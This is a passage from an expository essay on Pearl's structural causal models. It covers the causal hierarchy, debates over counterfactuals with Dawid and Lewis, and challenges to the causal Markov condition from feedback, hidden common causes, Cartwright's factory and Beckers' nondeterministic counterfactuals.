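The evidence usually leaves several background settings possible, and one then weights the result for each setting by its updated probability. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet, and we ask whether the pavement would have been wet if the sprinkler had been off. Abduction lowers the probability of rain to about 0.16, as before. Turning the sprinkler off in the model does not change the rain. The pavement would then be wet only if it was raining, so the probability that it would have been wet is also about 0.16.

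### The causal hierarchy

Here are three different probabilities of a wet pavement when the sprinkler is off:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Prediction: someone sees that the sprinkler is off | 0.51 |
| Intervention: someone turns the sprinkler off | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual: the sprinkler is on, but suppose it had been off | 0.16 |

Pearl ranks these kinds of question by the knowledge they require. Prediction requires only the joint distribution, and intervention also requires the causal structure. Counterfactuals generally require some information about the functions or the background variables as well.

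Some counterfactual answers, such as the 0.16 in the table, do not depend on which functions generate the rain. That figure concerns what would have happened to "treated" cases without the treatment, and Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, notes that observational data are enough to answer such questions whenever one can estimate the effect of the treatment by adjusting for suitable variables. In other cases the data only narrow the answer to a range. For example, when it is the dry season and not raining, the probability that it would have rained had it been the rainy season is 0.56 in the model with a single random number and 0.6 in one with a separate, independent draw for each season. Other functions that fit the same tables can give any value from 0.56 to 0.67. In Joe's case, the data do not constrain the answer at all.

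One of the three levels *collapses* to a lower one in a structural causal model if every other model that has the same endogenous variables and agrees with it about everything at the lower level also agrees with it about everything at the higher level. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that this almost never happens, in the sense that the models in which any level collapses have zero volume in a suitable space of models.

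The intervention level never collapses to the level of prediction. If the variables are dependent, for example, there is always another model that gives the same predictions but in which a single background variable produces all the dependence and no endogenous variable affects another. The counterfactual level can collapse to the intervention level, but only in special cases. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y copies it. Any model in which setting X has the same effects must also make Y a copy of X, so it gives the same answer to every counterfactual question. In typical models, a small change to the functions can alter the joint probabilities of potential responses without altering the result of any intervention.

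The theorem concerns whole levels, so it implies only that *some* counterfactual questions cannot be answered from experimental data alone. It does not rule out inference from data combined with assumptions, such as those in a causal graph, and Bareinboim and colleagues present it as a reason to state such assumptions explicitly. As with unfaithful distributions, exceptions that have zero volume need not be rare in practice, since people build many devices in which one part reliably copies another.

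### Dawid's objection

If no trial can distinguish the two models of Joe's death, one might doubt that the question about Joe belongs in science. The statistician Philip Dawid takes roughly this view. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000), he objects that no one can observe what would have happened otherwise or test assumptions about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary for working out a treatment's likely effects, and potentially misleading.

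Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that counterfactual claims are shorthand for predictions. One of Dawid's examples is the question "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Pearl takes this to ask how likely aspirin is to relieve the next headache of a person whose earlier headache went away after taking it. Researchers can find out by giving the same people aspirin repeatedly, provided their characteristics do not change. Pearl also thinks Dawid asks too much of a theory. Scientists should ask testable questions, he argues, but they may use concepts that no one can observe directly, just as they use negative numbers.

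Joe cannot be tested again, but *Causality* proposes an indirect test, which is to treat the survivors from the untreated group and see what share of them die. Randomisation ensures that patients who would die only if treated make up the same share of both groups. These patients all die in the treated group and all survive in the untreated group. Since half of each group died, the share of dead treated patients who would have recovered untreated equals the share of untreated survivors who would die if treated later. The no-effect model predicts that none of these survivors would die, and the two-group model predicts that all of them would.

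This test works only if each patient's u₂ stays the same until the second treatment. If none or all of the survivors died, that would be good evidence for one of the models. If half died, the population might contain a mixture of patients with fixed responses, or each patient's outcome might be a new coin toss each time. In the second case, treating the survivors would reveal nothing about what would have happened to Joe.

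Pearl's defence of determinism makes this problem worse. Dawid finds it fatalistic to suppose that each patient has a predetermined response. Pearl answers that u can include everything that might affect the response, even events after the treatment. But the more u includes, the less likely u is to be the same on the next occasion. Pearl's reply is convincing for stable traits, such as a lasting sensitivity to aspirin, but much less so for single events.

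Dawid (2014) still prefers to do without potential responses and deterministic functions. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describes causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which data from elsewhere help someone choose what to do. The two sides may be closer than they seem, at least about interventions. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, reformulate Dawid's theory and show that the result has the same structure as a type of graph based on potential outcomes.

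### Lewis's closest worlds

The philosopher David Lewis had already proposed in 1973 that "if A were true, B would be true" holds when, among the possible worlds where A is true, B is true in those closest to ours. But closeness is hard to define. Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 that most people accept the sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started", even though a world in which he presses a disconnected button resembles ours much more than a world with a nuclear war. Lewis responded with a set of priorities for judging closeness, such as avoiding large violations of natural law. Pearl considers these priorities ad hoc.

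Pearl's account does not need a measure of similarity. Only the equation for pressing the button changes, so the button stays connected and the war follows. The modeller still has to judge what to hold fixed when choosing the equations, and someone with different equations could reach a different verdict.

Galles and Pearl claimed in 1998, and Pearl repeated in *Causality*, that acyclic structural models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of Lewis's theory. Halpern's *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) shows that the claim is correct only in a limited sense. Acyclic models correspond to a special subclass of Lewis's structures, and the same sentences are valid in both. Pearl told Halpern that he had meant to restrict both sides of the comparison in this way. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses the correspondence to extend a definition of causation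 from structural models to possible worlds.

But Galles and Pearl's argument was wrong. Their language had no sentences with "or" in the if-clause, such as "if he had chosen a different running mate or spent his money more wisely, he would have won", so they ignored Lewis's axiom about such sentences. Halpern shows that one may need this axiom even to prove a sentence that does not contain "or".

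The mistake matters for models that have feedback but always have a unique solution. *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (Halpern, 2000) gives the example of X = Y and Y = −X, where each variable can be −1, 0 or 1. The only solution is that both are 0, and setting either variable determines the other. In this wider class of models, some sentences that are valid in Lewis's theory can be false. Conversely, a law called *reversibility* holds in these models but not in Lewis's theory. It says that if setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y already equals y. Closest worlds therefore cannot interpret Pearl's counterfactuals in general once there is feedback.

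## The causal Markov condition: why it holds and when it fails

The *causal Markov condition* links the mechanisms described by a causal graph to the frequencies found in data. Under this condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants in the graph, given its parents. In the sprinkler network, for example, the season should make no difference to whether the pavement is wet once we know whether it rained and whether the sprinkler was on. Pearl proves that a large class of structural causal models satisfies the condition. Most of the controversy is about whether real systems belong to that class.

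### Pearl's theorem

A structural causal model is *Markovian* if its graph has no cycles and its background variables are mutually independent. Theorem 1.4.1 of *Causality*, which goes back to work by Pearl and Verma from 1991, states that every Markovian model satisfies the causal Markov condition relative to its graph. The proof in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* takes only a few lines. In more detail, it runs as follows:

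1. Add the background variables to the graph. Each Uᵢ becomes a node with a single arrow, which points to Vᵢ.
2. In this larger graph, each Vᵢ is a function of its parents, so once we know their values, nothing else can tell us more about it. The background variables have no parents and are independent of each other. The distribution of all the variables together is therefore compatible with the larger graph.
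3. Apply d-separation. Let Z be the parents of Vᵢ in the original graph, and let W be any other non-descendant of Vᵢ. No path from Vᵢ to W can start through Uᵢ, which is a dead end. If a path starts through a parent in Z, that parent is the middle of a chain or fork and blocks the path. If it starts along an arrow out of Vᵢ, it must run into a collider before it reaches W, because otherwise W would be a descendant. The first such collider is itself a descendant of Vᵢ. Since the graph has no cycles, neither the collider nor anything downstream of it can be in Z, so it blocks the path.
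4. Drop the background variables. The independence found in step 3 concerns only Vᵢ, W and Z, so it still holds when we ignore the rest.

The argument works for any functions and any distributions of the background variables. Someone who accepts the graph can therefore assert the independences without knowing any probabilities.

Conversely, Druzdzel and Simon showed that functions with random inputs can reproduce the distribution of any Bayesian network. The thresholds that turned random numbers into rain and sprinkling are the simplest case, where each variable has two values. For a variable with four values, we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into four pieces, each as long as the probability of one value given the variable's parents. The variable takes the value whose piece contains the random number. Pearl adds that, except in some pathological cases, infinitely many other functional models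 produce the same distribution.

For a given graph, then, Markovian models and Bayesian networks allow the same distributions, and determinism alone adds no independences. A Markovian model can reproduce a network's distribution even when the graph is causally absurd, such as the one in which rain determines the season. The theorem's causal content lies in its premises that each equation represents a real mechanism and that the background variables are independent.

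### Why the background variables might be independent

Pearl derives the independence of the error terms from two causal assumptions. The first is that the model includes every variable that causes two or more of the others. The second is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1956 common-cause principle, also known as "no correlation without causation". According to this principle, if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or a third variable causes both.

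Suppose the background factors behind the rain and the sprinkler were dependent. By Reichenbach's principle, one would affect the other or something else would affect both. Either way, some background factor would influence both the rain and the sprinkler, and the first assumption requires the model to include any such factor.

Strictly, this argument needs the principle to hold for groups of variables as well as pairs. For example, the results of two fair coin tosses and a variable that records whether they match are pairwise independent, but any two of them determine the third. Background variables related in this way would violate the Markov condition even though no two of them are correlated.

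Pearl's assumptions have a practical advantage because people can judge them from what they know about mechanisms. They can ask whether any cause they left out of a variable's parents also affects another variable in the model, instead of whether the variable is independent of all its non-descendants given its parents.

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who developed a similar theory of causal graphs, take the condition as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes it as closer to an "empirical posit" that they expect to hold for well-chosen large-scale variables. They defend it by arguing that many systems satisfy it and that accepted scientific methods presuppose it. For example, in a randomised trial, a coin toss replaces all the usual causes of treatment. If the treatment had no effect on recovery, the Markov condition would make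 treatment and recovery independent, so researchers who find a correlation conclude that the treatment works.

This is a good reason not to reject the condition altogether. But a trial relies only on the special case in which the treatment has no parents in the graph. One could accept that case and still doubt that the effects of a common cause are always independent of each other given that cause.

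Pearl's version is a theorem, so it is always true but may not apply to a given system, whereas the axiom may be false of that system. In practice, researchers using either approach therefore have to ask whether the chosen variables are adequate.

### Hidden common causes and double-headed arrows

The most familiar way for the condition to fail is that a common cause is missing, such as the season in the sprinkler network. Without it, rain and the sprinkler have no parents, and neither is a descendant of the other, so the condition requires them to be independent. With the invented figures, it rains while the sprinkler is on with probability

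0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.07.

Independence would give 0.35 × 0.45, or about 0.16.

The season is now a background factor in two equations. The resulting model is *semi-Markovian*, meaning that its graph has no cycles but its background variables may be dependent. Its equations still have a unique solution, so interventions and counterfactuals remain well defined. Pearl marks the dependence with a double-headed arrow, rain ↔ sprinkler.

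We can apply d-separation to such a graph by treating the double-headed arrow as pointing into both variables. Nothing blocks the path rain ↔ sprinkler, so the graph no longer implies that the two are independent. It still implies that slipperiness is independent of rain once we know whether the pavement is wet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this use of d-separation is valid as long as the Markov condition holds for the full graph, including the hidden causes.

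People usually read a double-headed arrow as such a hidden cause. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017), for instance, introduces these arrows as a way to simplify a larger DAG by removing its unobserved variables. Zhao (2025), in *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs*, objects to treating the graph as shorthand for an unspecified larger DAG. Zhao prefers to give each variable its own noise term and to read a double-headed arrow as meaning only that two noise terms may be dependent, for whatever reason.

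The choice of reading can affect which distributions a graph allows. In the graph A ↔ B ↔ C ↔ D, A must be independent of C and D together, and D must be independent of A and B together. Suppose A, B and D are independent fair coin flips, and C matches B unless A and D are both heads, in which case C is the opposite of B. This distribution has the required independences, so Zhao's reading allows it. But if each arrow stands for a separate hidden cause, this rule for C can hold at most 75% of the time. That limit is a version of Bell's theorem, a result from the foundations of quantum mechanics, and Zhao traces the difference between the two readings to this theorem. In simpler cases, such as rain ↔ sprinkler, both readings allow the same distributions.

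Zhao mainly objects that the larger DAG adds an assumption that causal inference does not need. Rules equivalent to Pearl's do-calculus, which derives the effects of interventions from a graph, hold in exactly the models that Zhao defines, which do not presuppose Reichenbach's principle. Conclusions about effects depend on which arrows are missing, so Zhao wants researchers to focus on justifying those omissions rather than explaining the arrows they draw. Researchers who have scientific reasons to suspect a particular common cause should add it to the graph, even if they cannot measure it.

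This is a convincing case against making the larger DAG compulsory, but accepting it means giving up Reichenbach's principle, which lets someone who has ruled out every shared cause of two variables leave out the double-headed arrow between them. Without the principle, they must also assume that the noise terms are independent.

### Feedback

Pearl's theorem also requires a graph without cycles. With feedback, a model may not make definite predictions. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives two small examples. The equations x = y and y = x have infinitely many solutions, so they fit any distribution in which the two variables are always equal. The equations x = y + 1 and y = x have no solution.

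An intervention can turn a well-behaved model into one of these. Consider

x = y + z  
y = x  
z = x − 1.

The only solution is x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. But an intervention that sets z to 1 leaves no solution, and one that sets z to 0 leaves infinitely many.

Even when a cyclic model has a unique solution, d-separation can give the wrong answer. Bongers and colleagues show this with a model of four variables, two of which affect each other. The following equations have the same structure:

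x = sy + u₁  
y = tx + u₂

Here s and t are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that set the strength of the feedback, and u₁ and u₂ are independent noise terms with bell-curve distributions. The graph is s → x ⇄ y ← t. Every path between s and t contains a chain with x or y in the middle, so x and y together d-separate s from t.

Yet s and t are dependent given x and y. Their joint density given x and y is the product of a factor in s alone, a factor in t alone, and 1 − st. The factor 1 − st appears because the loop amplifies the noise by an amount that depends on both strengths, and it cannot be written as a function of s times a function of t.

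Bongers and colleagues list conditions under which ordinary d-separation still holds. It holds for linear models with a unique solution if each equation has its own noise term with a smooth enough distribution. Pearl's market model can meet these conditions because its coefficients are constants. For discrete variables, Pearl and Rina Dechter published a theorem in 1996, but Radford Neal found a counterexample. The corrected version requires a unique solution for each variable together with its ancestors, not just for the model as a whole.

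*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) describes a more cautious test for other cases, called *σ-separation*. Unlike in d-separation, a known middle node in a chain or fork blocks the path only if the path follows an arrow from it to a node outside its own feedback loop. In the example, the arrow from x leads to y, which is in the same loop, so x does not block the path, and the test no longer implies that s and t are independent. The test is valid if the equations of each loop have a unique solution for any given inputs. The two tests give the same results when the graph has no cycles.

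Pearl's theory can therefore handle feedback. The equations still define the model, but one has to check that they can be solved both before and after each intervention, and the graph implies fewer independences.

### Cartwright's factory

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raises a deeper objection, which applies even if no common cause is missing and there is no feedback. In *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition* (1999), she discusses a factory that makes a chemical by a genuinely random process. Each day the factory runs, it produces the chemical with probability 0.8. The process also produces a pollutant on exactly the days when it produces the chemical.

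The factory's operation is the only cause of both products, and neither causes the other. The Markov condition therefore requires them to be independent on days when the factory runs. The probability of getting both would then be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but it is actually 0.8. Cartwright concludes that when a cause acts by chance, nothing guarantees that it produces each of its effects independently.

The case does not contradict Pearl's theorem. In a structural model, the same background variable would appear in the equations for the chemical and the pollutant, so the model would be semi-Markovian. The dispute is about whether that variable stands for anything real. Pearl would expect it to, because he assumes that large-scale systems are deterministic underneath and that adding the hidden variables to the graph restores the Markov condition.

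An example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon supports this reply. A cue ball strikes two other balls, which may roll into opposite pockets. If we know only that there was a collision, learning where one ball went helps us predict where the other went. If we also know the cue ball's exact momentum, learning this no longer helps. In an ordinary factory there is probably a similar fact to discover, such as whether a certain reaction took place. Cartwright's example is therefore weak as a description of industrial chemistry.

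It is stronger as a point of logic, because she stipulates that there is no such fact, and physics has cases like the one she describes. Two particles can be prepared so that measuring their spin in the same direction always gives opposite results, even when the measurements are too far apart to affect each other. No local common cause makes the results independent. Pearl sets such experiments aside as esoteric and says he aims to preserve the intuitions they conflict with. That is reasonable for a theory of everyday causal reasoning, but it means that the Markov condition is not a universal law.

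Determinism may not be enough to guarantee the Markov condition, even outside quantum mechanics. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, imagines a variable X that takes each whole number from 1 to 100 with equal probability, and two other variables that copy it. A model replaces X with Z, which records only whether X is at most 40. When X is at most 40, each copy equals 10 with probability 1/40, but if the first copy equals 10, so does the second. The copies are therefore dependent given Z, and the Markov condition fails even though the example is deterministic.

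Pearl's remedy would be to add a hidden variable that supplies the missing detail. It would need at least 60 values to distinguish the numbers above 40. Beckers requires that the variables in a causal model can be set separately, so Z and the new variable would have at least 120 combinations, while X has only 100 values. At least one value of X would then have to cover more than one real state, which Beckers rules out by assuming that X is already the most detailed description possible.

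The obvious answer is to use X instead of Z. Beckers replies that no one has an independent criterion for choosing variables well, and that calling them well chosen only when the Markov condition holds does not help. The example shows that adding variables cannot always repair a model. It does not show that some systems have no adequate description, since the model with X satisfies the condition.

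### Does modularity imply the Markov condition?

Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended the condition in 1999 and 2004 without relying on determinism. They start from modularity, the idea that one can intervene on each variable separately. If we hold a variable's parents fixed, they argue, its remaining variation must come from influences on that variable alone, so this variation resembles the result of an intervention. If a second variable still varies with the first, intervening on the first would change the second, so the first causes the second. Variables that do not cause each other must therefore be independent once the parents are fixed.

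The factory example shows a weakness in this argument. Suppose someone brings in the chemical from elsewhere on a day when the factory is running. The probability of the pollutant stays at 0.8. But if we instead observe that the factory has made the chemical, the probability of the pollutant is 1. The system is modular in the sense that one can intervene on the chemical without disturbing the pollutant, but chance variation in the chemical does not act like an intervention.

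Defenders could answer that the two products come from a single mechanism and that the condition applies only to variables with separate mechanisms, but this defense narrows the condition. Hausman and Woodward's argument works if every variable has its own independent source of variation, but that assumption is close to Pearl's premise that the background variables are independent, which Cartwright disputes.

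Cartwright also doubts modularity itself. She points out that the shape of one chamber in a carburettor enters into several of the equations that describe how the device works, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one equation will change the others too. The example shows that modularity is not part of what it means to be a cause, but not that modularity is rare. A modeller can add the chamber's shape as a variable, but must still find another way to intervene on a single equation, or at least say what such an intervention would mean.

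### Counterfactuals without determinism

Pearl defines counterfactuals only for deterministic models, but Beckers offers a definition for nondeterministic ones. This definition applies only if the model satisfies the Markov condition, contains only variables that represent real properties, and is *causally complete*, meaning that it leaves out no information about the causes of any variable.

In the trial in which Joe took the treatment and died, Pearl would attribute the remaining chance to a background variable that sorts patients into four types: those who die with or without treatment, those who survive either way, those who die only if treated, and those who die only if untreated. Beckers objects that in a complete model there may be no real property that distinguishes these types.

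Beckers instead treats a variable's outcomes under different values of its parents as independent. The outcome under the actual values stays fixed, and the outcome under any other values is drawn separately at random. If untreated patients die with probability q, someone who was treated and died would have survived untreated with probability 1 − q. For Joe this gives 0.5, whereas Pearl's two models give 0 and 1.

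Beckers proves that this definition is equivalent to one that Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2024. Dawid, Pearl's main critic on counterfactuals, had suggested the same independence assumption in 2000 for cases in which all the relevant factors are known. The assumption is still a convention. Beckers calls it an artefact of the representation, meant to stop outcomes that never happened from carrying information about the one that did.

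The requirement of completeness also limits the definition's use. Patients differ in many ways that a trial does not record, so the figure of 0.5 would be justified for Joe only if none of those differences mattered. Beckers expects the definition to be most useful for systems that people have built, such as computer programs (including AI systems) and manufacturing processes. But Cartwright's factory violates the Markov condition, and Beckers does not know how to extend the definition to such cases.
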